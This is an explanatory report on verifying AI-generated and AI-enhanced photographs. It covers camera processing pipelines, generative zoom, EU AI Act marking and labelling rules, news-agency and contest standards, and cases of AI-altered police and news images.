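# Verifying AI-generated and AI-enhanced images: what detection can establish and how labelling rules would be enforced

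## How a photograph is made, edited and enhanced

Image verification means establishing where a picture came from and what has happened to it. Photographers have retouched their work since the days of film, but artificial intelligence has made verification harder. Generative models, programs trained on very large collections of pictures, can produce a photorealistic image from a line of text. Related programs in phones and editing software clean, sharpen, enlarge and fill in ordinary photographs, sometimes without the photographer asking. A single picture can therefore be partly recorded by a camera and partly generated by software. Editors, courts and police forces need to know which parts were generated, and lawmakers in the European Union and elsewhere have written rules that require labels.

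An AI-generated image comes entirely from a generative model. An AI-enhanced image starts as a photograph, which an AI tool then sharpens, enlarges, cleans or relights. The stated aim is to improve the picture without changing its subject. In an AI-edited image, someone has used an AI tool to deliberately add, remove or replace something. Conventional editing covers changes made without generative AI, such as cropping, colour correction and retouching by hand. The distinction between enhancement and editing depends on the tool's purpose, but a tool built only to improve a photograph can still change what it shows.

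### From sensor to file

A phone camera's sensor measures roughly 5 by 4 millimetres, compared with 36 by 24 in many professional cameras, and its smaller lens opening admits about a hundredth as much light. *Mobile Computational Photography*, a survey by three Google researchers and a university colleague (Delbracio, Kelly et al., 2021), describes how software compensates. Much of this processing happens within milliseconds on a dedicated chip, the image signal processor, and the order of the steps varies by manufacturer.

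While the camera app is open, the phone continuously records frames and keeps the latest ones in memory. When the user presses the shutter, the software picks a frame close to that instant as its base, lines the others up with it and merges them. Merging reduces noise, the random speckle that small sensors produce in dim light. Averaging N frames of a still scene divides the noise by √N, so eight frames leave about 35 percent of it. Google's HDR+ method, one of the first to reach a mass market, merges two to eight frames, which the camera underexposes so that bright areas keep their detail. The software merges the frames tile by tile, and where a tile differs from the base frame by more than noise would explain, perhaps because somebody moved, it uses the base frame instead. Even before any editing, such a photograph combines several moments very close together in time.

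The processor then corrects for the hardware. It subtracts the small signal the sensor produces even in darkness, fills in dead pixels from their neighbours and brightens the corners, where the lens delivers less light. Many cameras also straighten lines that the lens has bent.

Colour involves far more estimation. Each cell of the sensor measures only brightness, so manufacturers cover it with a red, green or blue filter. A sensor with 12 million cells yields 12 million numbers, but a colour picture of that size needs 36 million, three for every pixel. Software estimates the other 24 million from neighbouring cells, a process called demosaicing. Delbracio and colleagues observe that two thirds of the colour values are therefore invented, which may surprise people who know little about cameras. The software gives more weight to similar neighbours so that colours do not bleed across edges.

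Some of the remaining steps are matters of taste. The processor removes the colour cast of the lighting, then adjusts colours using tables that the maker's experts tuned by eye. Cameras sold in Asia and South America often produce more vivid images than those sold in Europe and North America. Tone mapping reduces the 1,024 to 16,384 brightness levels that a sensor can distinguish to the 256 or 1,024 of the finished file, and usually adds some contrast. Another round of noise removal averages each small patch with similar ones. If the maker sets it too strong, it removes fine texture along with the speckle.

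Sharpening then exaggerates the edges that remain. In the classic method, unsharp masking, the software blurs a copy of the picture, subtracts the copy from the original to isolate the fine detail, and adds a fraction of that detail back:

sharpened image = *u* + κ(*u* − *Gu*)

Here *u* is the picture, *Gu* its blurred copy and κ the strength of the effect. Finally, the phone compresses the result, typically as a JPEG, discarding detail that viewers are unlikely to miss. It also attaches metadata such as the time, location and exposure settings.

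Professionals often save the raw sensor data instead, but this only postpones the processing. Meding and Sorge (2024) point out in *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* that a digital photograph needs processing before a viewer can make sense of it. Being unprocessed therefore cannot be the test of an authentic picture. A better test is where the picture's information comes from. The classic steps use fixed rules to compute every value from measurements of the scene, while a trained neural network also draws on what it learned from other pictures.

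AI processing now happens inside the camera itself. *Neural Imaging Pipelines* (2019) reviewed networks that performed demosaicing, noise removal and merging, and early attempts to replace the entire chain with learned components. Seven years later, Joshua Cho, who heads Samsung's camera team, said in MySmartPrice's *From Megapixels to Meaning* that "starting with Galaxy S26, we have fully moved to AI-based image signal processing". His remark, made in a launch interview, does not establish which steps a network performs or how much it adds.

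### Why enlargement invents detail

Suppose software enlarges a photograph four times in each direction. Every measured pixel becomes a block of sixteen, and the software has to choose sixteen values whose average matches the one value, *y*, that the camera recorded:

(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*₁₆) / 16 = *y*

One equation cannot determine sixteen unknowns. If *y* is 128, a medium grey on a scale from 0 to 255, every pixel in the block may be 128, or half may be 28 and the other half 228. The second case allows 12,870 arrangements, including a vertical edge, a horizontal edge and a checkerboard, and the camera would have recorded 128 for all of them. Neighbouring pixels help with the guess, since edges tend to continue, but each neighbour adds sixteen unknowns. Removing blur has the same problem, because endless combinations of a sharp scene and a type of blur produce the same soft photograph.

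Simple interpolation produces smooth transitions between pixels, so the enlargement looks soft. Learned methods tend to produce results that resemble their training pictures. RAISR, a method from 2017, uses pairs of small and large versions of the same images to learn a separate filter for each kind of local structure, such as a strong diagonal edge. Deep networks extend the principle to textures and whole objects. Delbracio and colleagues wrote in 2021 that deep networks required too much computation for widespread use on phones, but phones have since become powerful enough. Google's Pixel 10 Pro, from 2025, runs a diffusion model, a generative model that forms an image by removing noise. According to Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action*, the model uses the few shapes and colours the camera captured and then "fills in the rest of the missing information".

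Some zoom methods gather real detail. A hand always trembles slightly, which shifts the image on the sensor by a fraction of a pixel between frames. Each extra frame therefore supplies new measurements of the same scene, adding equations to the one above. Delbracio and colleagues put the gain at no more than about a doubling of magnification, on top of what the lens provides. According to Google's *How Pixel’s AI Zoom Delivers Clear Photos From Far Away*, the Pixel 11 Pro combines a burst of frames for zoom up to 30 times. Beyond that, generative AI rebuilds the picture with "new, detail-rich pixels", up to the limit of 120 times that Boone and Rathi (2026) announced in August in *The Pixel 11 series*.

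These guesses can be wrong. In August 2025 a Reddit user tried the Pixel 10 Pro XL in a shop and posted the results. PhoneArena reported that a zoomed picture contained text unrelated to the original, and Android Authority described artwork that had turned into sharpened blobs. One person's test in a shop is weak evidence of how often this happens, and in another early comparison a cityscape at 30x zoom came out much better. Still, this pattern is what one would expect from a method that fills in likely detail. Brickwork and foliage repeat, so a likely guess is usually close enough, but small differences matter in letters, number plates and faces, where a likely guess may be wrong. Android Authority noted that Google told reporters it does not use the diffusion model on people.

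### From noise reduction to full generation

AI tools for photographs range from light cleaning to complete invention, and one program may offer nearly the whole range. Adobe's *View AI Edit Status and manage updates* lists Denoise and Super Resolution, an upscaler, alongside tools that remove passers-by or generate new surroundings. Denoise makes one of the milder changes, estimating what a speckled photograph would look like clean. Upscaling, as on the Pixel, adds texture that the sensor never resolved. Face repair also adds detail, but the consequences can be more serious, because a model trained on sharp portraits can turn a blurred face into a convincing one whose features come largely from other people.

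Object removal deletes something from the scene and fills the gap with invented background. Apple's Clean Up tool does this in the iPhone's Photos app. Its companion, Extend, expands the frame and fills the new margin. In a June 2026 interview, *Apple’s Camera Chief Thinks AI Can Give You Superpowers*, Apple's iPhone camera chief, Jon McCormack, said that Clean Up cannot delete the main subject and that Extend works only once, by 25 percent. If that figure refers to area, a fifth of the finished picture does not come from the sensor's measurements. If it refers to both width and height, the share is 36 percent. Full generation uses no sensor measurements at all. Apple (2026) added photorealistic output to Image Playground, which makes pictures from a description.

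A small edit can change a photograph's meaning more than a large one. Noise reduction may slightly alter almost every pixel without changing what the scene shows, while Clean Up can replace a small patch and remove the only other witness to an event.

### Samsung's moon and Google's Best Take

In March 2023 the Reddit user ibreakphotos accused Samsung of faking its customers' photographs of the moon. The user had pointed a Samsung phone at a blurred picture of the moon on a computer screen, and the phone had produced a photograph with crisp lunar texture. According to PetaPixel's *Samsung Accused of Faking Zoomed Photos of the Moon with AI* (2023), Samsung denied that it replaces users' photographs with existing ones.

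Samsung (2023) then published its own account of how its phones photograph the moon. At 25 times zoom or more, the phone merges over ten frames. A feature called Scene Optimizer checks whether the picture contains the moon, using a neural network trained on lunar shapes from full to crescent. If it finds the moon, the phone darkens the surrounding sky and applies a "detail enhancement engine", also a neural network, to the merged picture. Scene Optimizer cannot recognize the moon when clouds obscure it.

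A network can hold the look of the moon in its learned parameters and add craters without pasting in a stored photograph. Either way, some of the detail did not come through the lens, so the accusation and the denial are closer than they sound. The added detail is usually correct because the moon always turns nearly the same face to the earth. Meding and Sorge therefore regard such a picture as normally authentic, since it shows the actual moon and the AI only overcomes a technical limit. They see a problem when the phone misidentifies something else as the moon, or when viewers assume that other objects in the frame are rendered just as faithfully and read meaning into their lack of detail.

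Best Take, a feature of Google's Pixel phones, is the opposite case. The phone takes a series of group photographs, and the software swaps faces between them so that everyone is smiling with open eyes. Meding and Sorge trace the idea to a 2012 research paper by Rajvi Shah and Vivek Kwatra. The camera recorded each face, but the finished picture can show a group that never looked that way at any single moment. Usually nobody would mind. But the frames may span ten seconds, and in that time, as Meding and Sorge observe, a person may stop smiling because the others are laughing at a joke at their expense, and Best Take would restore the smile.

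In the original Best Take, the user chooses the faces. Google's *Pixel Auto Best Take* (2026) describes a newer version that takes a series of photos and combines them into one image after a single press of the shutter. This version examines up to 150 frames in the background, according to Android Central's *How to use Best Take on a Google Pixel*.

### What runs without a request

On the phones and programs of 2026, makers mostly apply enhancement by default and leave deliberate editing to the user.

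| Device or program | AI processing | What starts it |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung Galaxy S26 | AI-based image signal processing | Taking a photograph |
| Samsung Galaxy phones since the S21 | Scene Optimizer's moon enhancement | Photographing the moon, unless the user has switched the feature off |
| Google Pixel 11 Pro | Generative zoom | Zooming past 30 times |
| Google Pixel 10 | Auto Best Take | Photographing a group, with two camera settings turned on |
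| iPhone with iOS 27 | Clean Up, Extend | The user picks the tool |
| Samsung Galaxy phones | Photo Assist, a generative editor | The user turns it on and asks for an edit |
| Adobe Lightroom | Adaptive Profiles, which adjust tone and colour | The user selects a profile |

The Pixel entries fit the division least well. A person who zooms in on a distant sign has asked for a closer view and may not realise that a generative model will draw part of it. Google requires the user to turn on both Top Shot and Auto Best Take, but Auto Best Take can then change the content of group photographs without a further request. Adobe leaves more to the photographer, and even its AI colour adjustment runs only when the user enables it, as Adobe's *Adaptive Profiles* (2025) explains.

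### Did AI play a part, did the content change, does the picture mislead?

Arguments about altered photographs often run these questions together, though the answers vary independently.

An edit can use AI without changing a photograph's content. Specks of dust on a camera's sensor leave spots in the sky of every photograph. Editors used to mark these spots by hand, but Meding and Sorge demonstrate a program, Luminar Neo, that finds and removes them automatically. This corrects a fault in the camera and leaves the pictured scene unchanged. Conversely, a retoucher can change the content without AI, for example by deleting a person from a group photograph.

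An unedited photograph can also mislead. The photographer's position, the focal length and the lighting can make the same object look very different, and advertisers use all three to manipulate viewers. A photograph of an old flood also misleads if someone posts it as today's news.

Whether a picture deceives people after AI has changed its content depends on how it is used. Samsung's *Turning Your Travel Moments Into Lasting Memories ②* (2026) shows a photograph of a half-eaten cake that the Galaxy S26 Ultra made whole after the instruction "Make it look uneaten". The edited picture would fool no one in the album of the people who ate the cake, but it would be false evidence if attached to a complaint that the café's cake was inedible. Similarly, the moon photographs can serve as holiday souvenirs but could mislead an astronomer looking for a fresh crater.

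Measuring how much an edit changes the pixels does not establish whether it changes what the photograph shows. Meding and Sorge demonstrated this with two altered versions of one photograph, one with a stylised pistol added and one with slightly different brightness around a hand. They calculated each version's root mean square difference from the original, which is the square root of the average squared change in colour values. Both versions scored 1.83, so by this measure the two edits are equally large. This matters in law as well, because the EU's AI Act exempts tools for "standard editing" and those that do not "substantially alter" the input.

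### Detectors, watermarks and signed metadata

Forensic detectors, one of three kinds of verification method, are programs that judge an image's origin from traces in its pixels rather than from a mark placed there on purpose. Demosaicing, the step in which a camera estimates the full colour of each pixel, leaves such traces, and so do generative models. Neural processing inside the camera makes photographs harder to distinguish from generated images, because an unedited photograph may now carry a network's traces too.

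A watermark is an imperceptible signal that a generating or editing tool adds to an image's pixels for software to read later. Apple announced in June 2026 that its Photos app would add SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind, to photographs edited with its AI tools. By the iPhone 18 Pro's launch in September, Apple planned to introduce the watermark in a later update and apply it to most edited images, depending on the edit, according to TechRepublic's *Apple Unveils iPhone 18 Pro*.

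Signed metadata is a record attached to the image file that describes how the image was produced, with a digital signature that stops matching if anyone tampers with the record. The open technical standard for it is C2PA, which users see as Content Credentials. Watermarks and signed metadata are meant to be read by machines, while a label is meant for people, like the visible notice of AI use that Samsung's *Photo Assist* adds to edited pictures.

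Any of these methods can make two kinds of error. A false positive is an image that the method wrongly flags as AI-generated or AI-altered, and a false negative is an AI-generated or AI-altered image that it misses. The false positive rate is the share of unaltered images that the method flags, so 20 flagged out of 1,000 is a rate of 2 percent. Detectors commonly produce a score, and setting the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other. What counts as an error also depends on the question. If a detector flags a Galaxy S26 snapshot because a neural network processed it, the result is correct for someone asking whether AI was involved, but it is a false positive for a newspaper that wants to know whether somebody altered the scene.

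## Where European law and press rules draw the line between editing and manipulation

The EU's AI Act takes account of both AI involvement and changes to the scene. Article 50 creates two duties for images. Providers, the companies that develop an AI system or have one developed and offer it under their own name, must build a machine-readable marking into its output. Deployers, who use an AI system under their own authority for anything beyond personal, non-professional activity, must visibly label deep fakes. A newspaper or an advertising agency can be a deployer, but somebody tidying up holiday photographs is not.

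Both duties need a written line between editing and manipulation. The Act draws it in the definition of a deep fake in Article 3(60) and in two exceptions to the marking duty in Article 50(2). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, interpret the definition and the exceptions with long lists of examples. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

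### What counts as a deep fake

A picture or recording is a deep fake under Article 3(60) if it meets four conditions:

1. AI generated or manipulated it.
2. It is an image, audio or video. Text falls under a separate rule.
3. It "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events".
4. It "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful".

Meding and Sorge, who work on law and computing at two German universities, argued in 2024 that the word "manipulated" leaves too much open because it sets no minimum amount of editing. Every digital photograph needs processing, so the word alone cannot separate a sharpened photograph from a falsified one. The Commission now bases the threshold on the effect on viewers. A picture is not a deep fake if AI changes only insignificant details, such as the lighting or a passer-by in the background, and viewers would judge its authenticity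 much as before.

Lawyers also disagreed over whether "existing" means that a generated face must belong to a real person or need only look like real people. The Commission chose the broader reading, which requires only that the subject could plausibly exist or have existed. A photorealistic portrait of an invented person can therefore be a deep fake, but an image of a dragon or of an elephant driving a car cannot. The Commission reasons, correctly, that plausible inventions can also deceive people. But this reading goes well beyond the ordinary meaning of "existing", which a court might still apply.

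The definition also refers to "a person" rather than an average person. The deployer has to consider the audience it can reasonably foresee, including children, older people and others who know little about AI. A picture that would mislead only people in these groups may count as a deep fake. The deployer need not intend to deceive anyone for the definition to apply, and need not anticipate strangers sharing the picture beyond its intended audience. Context also matters. Cinema audiences do not expect the prairie behind an actor to be real, so an AI-generated one does not make the film a deep fake.

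In the Commission's reading of the definition, authenticity concerns how the content was made, and truthfulness concerns whether what it shows is correct. Meding and Sorge normally regard Samsung's moon photographs as authentic. Under the Commission's definitions, the photographs are truthful, but their authenticity is less certain because a neural network supplied some of the detail. They are probably exempt as a minor enhancement, at least when nobody relies on that detail.

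In advertising, an AI-generated picture that makes a product look better than it does in real life counts as a deep fake if it can mislead buyers. Placing an accurately shown product against an AI-generated landscape does not make the picture a deep fake.

### The two exceptions for editing tools

The marking duty applies to much more than deep fakes. Article 50(2) mentions systems "generating" synthetic content, so it was not entirely clear whether it covered tools that alter existing photographs. The Commission has confirmed that it does, even when most of the picture came from a camera. Without exceptions, a phone that uses AI to remove noise would have to mark every photo.

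The Act therefore exempts AI systems to the extent that they either assist with "standard editing" or do not "substantially alter" the deployer's "input data" or its semantics (what the data represents). Neither the articles nor the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the front) define these phrases.

Meding and Sorge considered whether Best Take, the Google feature that swaps faces between group photographs, falls under the exception for "standard editing". One argument for exempting it is that photographers have long combined several exposures to capture bright and dark areas together or to make panoramas, and few people object. Using AI cannot disqualify a tool, because the exception would then exempt nothing. But Google marketed Best Take as something special, and it targets particular parts of the picture and people's facial expressions. Meding and Sorge concluded that it could produce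 deep fakes outside the exception, but expected courts to manage such cases.

The Commission has since described standard editing as preparing existing content for publication or distribution without generating new content. Editing goes beyond this when a material change affects the content's "meaning, style or intent". Google's Best Take seems to go beyond standard editing, because the Commission's examples of changes that need marking include face replacement and composites that alter how people or events appear. On that reading, Google would have to mark the group photograph, but the parent who made it at a birthday party would not have to label it.

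Meding and Sorge had a more serious objection to the phrase "input data". Let *D* mean that the pixels changed substantially and *S* that the meaning did. They read the exception as applying when either change is absent:

exempt if (not *D*) or (not *S*)

In one paper's example, adding a pistol to a photograph changed the pixels no more than a slight brightness adjustment did. The tool therefore arguably did not substantially alter the input data, so it escapes the duty even though the photograph's meaning has changed completely. The paper calls this "an unnecessary backdoor" and recommends deleting the reference to input data, leaving only the semantics.

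The Commission treats an alteration as substantial if the system has significantly manipulated the data or its semantics. Both changes must then be absent:

exempt if (not *D*) and (not *S*)

This covers the pistol. Taken literally, it would also cover noise reduction, which may alter nearly every pixel without changing the meaning. The Commission avoids that result by listing noise reduction as exempt and making the assessment depend largely on meaning, style and intent. In practice, the outcome now depends mostly on *S*, which is close to what Meding and Sorge wanted. But the wording of the Act has not changed, so a provider facing a fine could still argue in court for the more generous reading.

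The table sorts the Commission's examples for photographs by the kind of change.

| Kind of change | Exempt from marking | Marking required |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and sharpness | Noise reduction, sharpening, pixel filling for clarity | No example given |
| Light and colour | Minor colour correction, lightening or darkening, turning black and white into colour | Extreme lightening, darkening or colour changes that alter the meaning |
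| Marks and objects | Removing dust spots and red-eye | Removing, replacing or inserting objects or people so that the meaning changes |
| Faces and bodies | Blurring or pixelating faces | Replacing a face or modifying it substantially, altering body shape or skin colour |
| Background and frame | Minor cropping, deleting or obscuring the background, filling in edges to fit a new format | Composites that change how people, objects or events appear |

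The exemption applies to each picture separately. If one program can both remove dust and insert people, its provider has to mark only the pictures with inserted people. Clear cases are easy enough to sort this way, and the lists improve on two undefined phrases, but harder cases depend on information the software does not have.

### An upscaled face

Suppose a freelance photographer uses an AI tool to enlarge one man's blurred face in a crowd picture to four times its width and height, then sells the picture to a newspaper. Sharpening and pixel filling for clarity are on the exempt list, while "substantial facial modification" is on the list of edits that are not exempt. Which list applies depends on whether the new face differs from the man's real one, and the blurred file does not contain that information. A provider could reasonably conclude that it need not mark the picture.

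Whether the picture is a deep fake depends on how the newspaper uses it. If the paper prints the face large so that readers can recognise the man, they will mistake features the AI invented for ones the camera recorded, and there is a strong case for a label. If he remains one small figure in a crowd, the enlargement hardly affects anyone's judgement. The duty to label falls on the freelancer, who used the tool. The newspaper only distributes the result, and without a marking in the file it may never learn that AI drew the face.

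### A removed bystander

According to the Commission, removing a person from an image calls for marking if it changes the "meaning and substance of the content". Its passage on deep fakes gives removing a passer-by as an example of an insignificant change to the background. Removing a passer-by from a portrait taken on a busy street therefore requires neither a marking nor a label. If the person removed was the only other witness to an assault, the picture needs a marking, and a professional who publishes it as a record of the event must also label it.

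The software performs the same operation in both cases and has no information about who the person was. Another exemption adds to the problem, because "deleting and obscuring backgrounds" could cover removing anyone who is standing in the background. A cautious provider will mark every removal, including those in many ordinary beach photographs, while a less cautious one can cite the backgrounds exemption and mark very few.

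The Commission is stricter about journalism. Substantial AI editing of the background in a news picture, beyond standard editorial practice, may change how viewers judge its authenticity. But minor cropping is exempt, so a photographer could crop out a witness who stood at the edge of the frame.

### A darkened sky

The Commission lists darkening both among the edits that are exempt from marking and among those that require it, using the words "extreme" and "change the meaning" to separate them. For example, using an AI tool to slightly darken a pale afternoon sky above a factory fire is exempt if it only brings out the clouds, but the picture needs marking if the tool darkens the sky so much that the afternoon looks like night or the smoke disappears.

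No measurement of brightness could replace those words, because a slight change may hide a faint plume of smoke, while a drastic one may only darken an empty blue sky. It is more useful to ask whether the change hides or falsifies something that matters to the viewer. The news agency Reuters applied a similar test to Photoshop. According to a copy of its rules on the photography site Fotoferia, staff may not mislead viewers by using tone and colour "to disguise elements of an image".

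### Clarity tools and edits by hand

The Commission's definition of standard editing excludes generating new content, yet some of the edits on its exempt list do generate new content. Pixel filling for clarity adds detail that the camera did not record, and filling in the edges adds scenery that was outside the frame. Colourising requires guessing the colour of every pixel, which is harmless for grass but may be wrong for a flag, a uniform or a bruise.

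It is fair to read the list as only giving examples, with the general test still applying. The entry on pixel filling ends with "other non-substantive edits", which implies that filling must be non-substantive too. But under this reading, the provider must still make case-by-case judgements about meaning, which the list was supposed to make unnecessary.

Article 50 also applies only to AI systems. If a skilled retoucher deleted the witness by hand, copying patches of wall over the figure, the picture would need neither a marking nor a label, even if it matched the AI version pixel for pixel. Viewers therefore cannot assume that an unlabelled picture is unaltered. Other laws may still apply, such as EU consumer law on misleading advertising and some countries' rules on retouched photographs.

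### Regulating the tool or the effect

A rule based on the tool is easier to apply. A provider knows that its model ran and can mark the image at once, without judging what the picture means or where it will appear. An inspector can run the tool and check the file. Another reason to single out AI is that it lets people with no retouching skill make convincing alterations quickly and cheaply. The Commission lists "manipulation at scale" among the risks the duties are meant to reduce.

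A rule that requires a marking for any use of AI covers far too much. Once phones use neural networks for every photograph, nearly all photographs would carry the marking, and viewers would learn very little from it.

A rule based on an image's effect addresses the harm itself. It covers a misleading picture whether a model or a retoucher made it, and leaves out a clean photograph of a cathedral, which misleads nobody. Meding and Sorge describe changes to an image's meaning as the reason legislators saw a need to regulate deep fakes. But somebody has to judge that meaning, and for that they need the original picture and some knowledge of how people will use the altered one.

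The Act combines the two approaches. A duty arises only if AI is involved, and the edit's effect then determines whether an exception applies. This is sensible for labels, because a deployer usually knows where a picture will appear and who will see it. It works much less well for the marking duty, because the provider must predict the effect of edits it will never see. Software can record which operation ran much more reliably than it can judge what the operation meant. The marking duty would therefore be easier to apply and enforce if it depended only on the operation, with exemptions only for operations that cannot add or remove content.

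### How news agencies and World Press Photo decide

News organisations faced this problem before legislators did, and most of them rely on professional practice. The American news agency AP bases its guidance on generative AI on a general rule: "we do not alter any elements of our photos, video or audio". Poynter (2023) reported that the AP therefore forbids staff to use generative AI to add or subtract any elements. The rule applies equally to retouching by hand.

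Reuters' *Standards & Values* bars journalists from altering pictures "beyond the methods normally used to prepare content for editorial use". The Commission's description of standard editing is similar and also refers to the practices of each sector. "Normally" works as a standard inside a news agency, where editors have similar training and a journalist who breaks the rule can lose their job, but it offers less guidance to a phone maker whose customers include journalists, estate agents and teenagers.

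Reuters also ruled out AI-generated photographs until the tools met its standards for accuracy and reliability, according to a staff memo published in *What Reuters is telling its journalists about using artificial intelligence* (Roush, 2023). The memo allowed an exception for stories about generative AI itself, with approval from senior editors and clear disclosure.

Other organisations regulate the tool. The German agency dpa distributes no news photographs that anyone has generated or manipulated with AI, and it includes this rule in its contracts with regular suppliers. Getty Images' *Editorial Standards* go further and prohibit AI-based post-production tools in editorial pictures, except for limited retouching of staged portraits that does not alter the facts. A photographer who removes noise with an AI program apparently breaks Getty's rule even if the scene is unchanged, but AI noise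 removal in the camera before the file is saved does not, because it is not post-production.

World Press Photo, which runs an international contest for photojournalists, has the most detailed rules. Under its *What counts as manipulation*, written for the 2026 contest, entrants may not add, rearrange, reverse, distort or remove people or objects. The only exceptions are cropping out extraneous details and removing sensor dust or scratches on scanned negatives. Using generative fill leads to automatic disqualification, and the *Frequently asked questions* for the 2027 contest repeat the ban. Entrants may use AI noise removal and automatic colour and contrast adjustments within limits set by the organisers and the jury.

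World Press Photo and the Commission disagree most clearly about enlargement. The contest bans all AI-powered enlarging tools, naming Adobe Super Resolution and Topaz Photo AI, because they "introduce new information". It would disqualify the upscaled face, although the marking duty might not apply to that image. The contest also forbids copying material along the border to make a neat crop, while the Commission exempts filling in edges to fit a format. Removing the bystander would disqualify a picture regardless of who the person was. The global jury would review the darkened sky and exclude the picture if the change in tone significantly obscured or eliminated information.

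World Press Photo can apply such rules because it can compare each picture with an earlier version, which someone who sees a picture on social media cannot do. According to its *Why manipulation matters*, the first rule on manipulation dates from 2009, and since 2014 photographers who reach the late rounds have had to submit their original files. World Press Photo's *Verification process* requires either the raw file or a full-size JPEG from the camera with at least the three frames before it and the three after. If a bystander appears in those six frames but not in the submitted picture, the difference is easy to spot.

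Strict rules also exclude honest work. In Glyn Dewis' *Focus Stacking, AI and What Counts as a Photograph*, a photographer notes that the 2026 World Press Photo contest accepts phone pictures only in standard mode, so portrait mode and HDR, which combines exposures to keep detail in bright and dark areas, disqualify an entry. The contest also accepts only single-frame photographs and no multiple exposures. Many phones merge several frames even for an ordinary snapshot. On phones with neural processing, the unedited photograph that the contest uses as its reference may already contain detail that software added.

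## Case reports of enhanced photographs in police work, news and court

A photo contest can demand the camera's original file, but people who see a picture on a police Facebook page or on television usually cannot. To check it, they have to compare it with something else, such as the object it shows, another recording of the event or a witness's account. In many incidents journalists have documented since 2025, the person who used the AI tool only wanted a clearer or tidier picture of the same thing.

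### A Fender bass with a Squier logo

On 16 September 2026, police in Auckland, New Zealand, posted a photograph of an officer and three music shop workers holding a bass guitar. Police had recovered the instrument more than three years after it was stolen. The caption described a Fender worth NZ$4,299, but the bass in the picture carried the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand. Commenters ridiculed the valuation, and one put the price at $600.

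The fullest account is News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026), which the site says AI wrote, based on reporting by the public broadcaster RNZ. The shop's manager told RNZ that the instrument really was an American Fender Jazz bass. When he asked police about the logo, they said the bass had looked "too blurry" in the original shot, so they had used AI to improve it. Police deleted the post after RNZ sent them questions. In a statement, they called the photograph "genuine" but confirmed that a staff member had used AI "to enhance the focus", against police processes. The Otago Daily Times also reported the admission, under the headline *Cops admit using AI on pic posted to their Facebook*.

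Checking the picture of the bass didn't require a forensic detector, because the bass itself was available for comparison. Officers had found it through an online listing with a serial number that matched the stolen instrument's, so they didn't need the photograph to identify it. But the comparison can only reveal changes to the bass. The tool may also have altered the four people in the picture, and a slightly different jawline is much harder to notice than a wrong brand name. RNZ asked police for the unaltered image and for details of how much the tool had changed, but by 18 September police had not even named the tool.

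Under New Zealand police policy, staff should label AI output and name the tool unless there is a clear operational reason for secrecy. A label would have warned readers that AI was involved, but it would not have identified the brand of the bass. The European Commission's lists, which exempt sharpening from marking, also fit this case poorly, because the staff member asked for sharpening and the tool changed what the object appeared to be.

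### Drug seizures in Westbrook and Vancouver

In June 2025, police in Westbrook, Maine, posted a picture of items from a drug seizure, including white powder in plastic bags, a scale and a spoon. According to The Star's *US police say they mistakenly posted AI-generated drug seizure photo on Facebook* (2025), an officer had asked ChatGPT to add a police badge to the photograph, not to improve it, but the chatbot also changed the evidence shown.

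Social media users noticed gibberish text and hazy edges in an evidence photo that a police department had posted. The department first denied using AI, then confirmed it, apologised and published the original and edited pictures side by side, according to Slashdot's *Police Department Apologizes for Sharing AI-Doctored Evidence Photo on Social Media*, which draws on the Portland Press Herald. The department said it had never realised a "photoshop app" could alter a photograph "so substantially". The denial seems to have been an honest mistake, which is a reason to treat an organisation's word about its own picture as weaker evidence than the original file.

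A year later, Vancouver police used software to edit the names of accused people out of a photograph of seized drugs and cash, according to Steacy (2026) in *Vancouver police explain ‘made with AI’ image of seized drugs, cash*. The edited picture appeared to show $50 bills labelled "20". It carried a "made with AI" label on X but not on Facebook, where commenters asked whether the police were faking evidence.

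The police took the picture down and replaced it with the original, cropped to remove the names. Cropping did everything the department had wanted the software to do, without altering the banknotes. The police did not answer questions about whether they had a policy on AI in public communications.

In both cases, the altered picture harmed the public's trust in later police photographs. It did not destroy any evidence, since the police presumably still had the physical evidence.

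### Suspects whose faces nobody can check

Enhancing a picture of an unknown suspect is more dangerous because police have nothing to check the result against. They publish the picture because they don't know what the person looks like.

In September 2026 the sheriff's office in Martin County, North Carolina, posted an AI-altered image to help identify people connected to a break-in at the East Carolina Motor Speedway. Weston (2026) reports in *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence* that the office then removed the image, and that Sheriff Drew Robinson announced it would stop using AI to enhance suspect photographs. A ban makes more sense here than a label, because someone who recognises an invented face will report an innocent person, and someone who knows the real suspect may see no resemblance and stay silent.

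During the search for the killer of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, the FBI published blurred surveillance pictures of a man in a cap and sunglasses. Social media users soon posted AI-sharpened versions that changed his face and clothing. A sheriff's office in southern Utah shared one and later warned that it appeared to be AI-enhanced. According to prosecutors, the parents of Tyler Robinson, who was later charged, recognised him from the images that the authorities had released. People who know someone well can often recognise them from a poor photograph, which weakens the argument that the public needs a sharper one.

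Upscaling starts from a few measurements of the face, but a model has none for the part a mask covers. After a federal immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis in January 2026, users asked Grok, the chatbot on X, to reveal the masked agent's face. *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun* (Briceño, 2026) notes that the result showed a completely different person. AFP's *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (2026) counted dozens of posts with images that claimed to "unmask" the agent.

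### One blurred frame from Minneapolis

On 24 January 2026, federal agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse. Someone used an AI tool to sharpen a dark, blurred frame from a bystander's video, and the resulting image spread across several social networks.

Thompson (2026), in *AI-Altered Image Of Immigration Officers' Scuffle With Alex Pretti*, traced the frame for the fact-checking site Lead Stories. Many copies of the video had already been brightened or sharpened, so she chose one that appeared unenhanced and found the matching moment 1 minute and 3 seconds in. She then laid the AI version over the frame. In the AI version, the agent kneeling beside Pretti had no head or hands. Another agent's hand appeared where his head should have been, in enough detail to show a wedding band, and the end of a boot had become a chunk of ice.

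Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) compared the image with the same moment in the video and found the same faults. Both fact-checkers accepted that the general shapes came from a real recording. Snopes also compared viral images of the shooting with verified footage to identify how they differed.

The object in Pretti's right hand mattered more than the headless agents, which are easy to dismiss as a glitch. Officials had said that Pretti threatened the agents with a gun, and some viewers thought the enhanced picture showed one. Thompson reports that other videos show an agent in a grey coat disarming Pretti before the moment in the frame. According to AFP, analysis of verified footage showed that Pretti was holding a phone.

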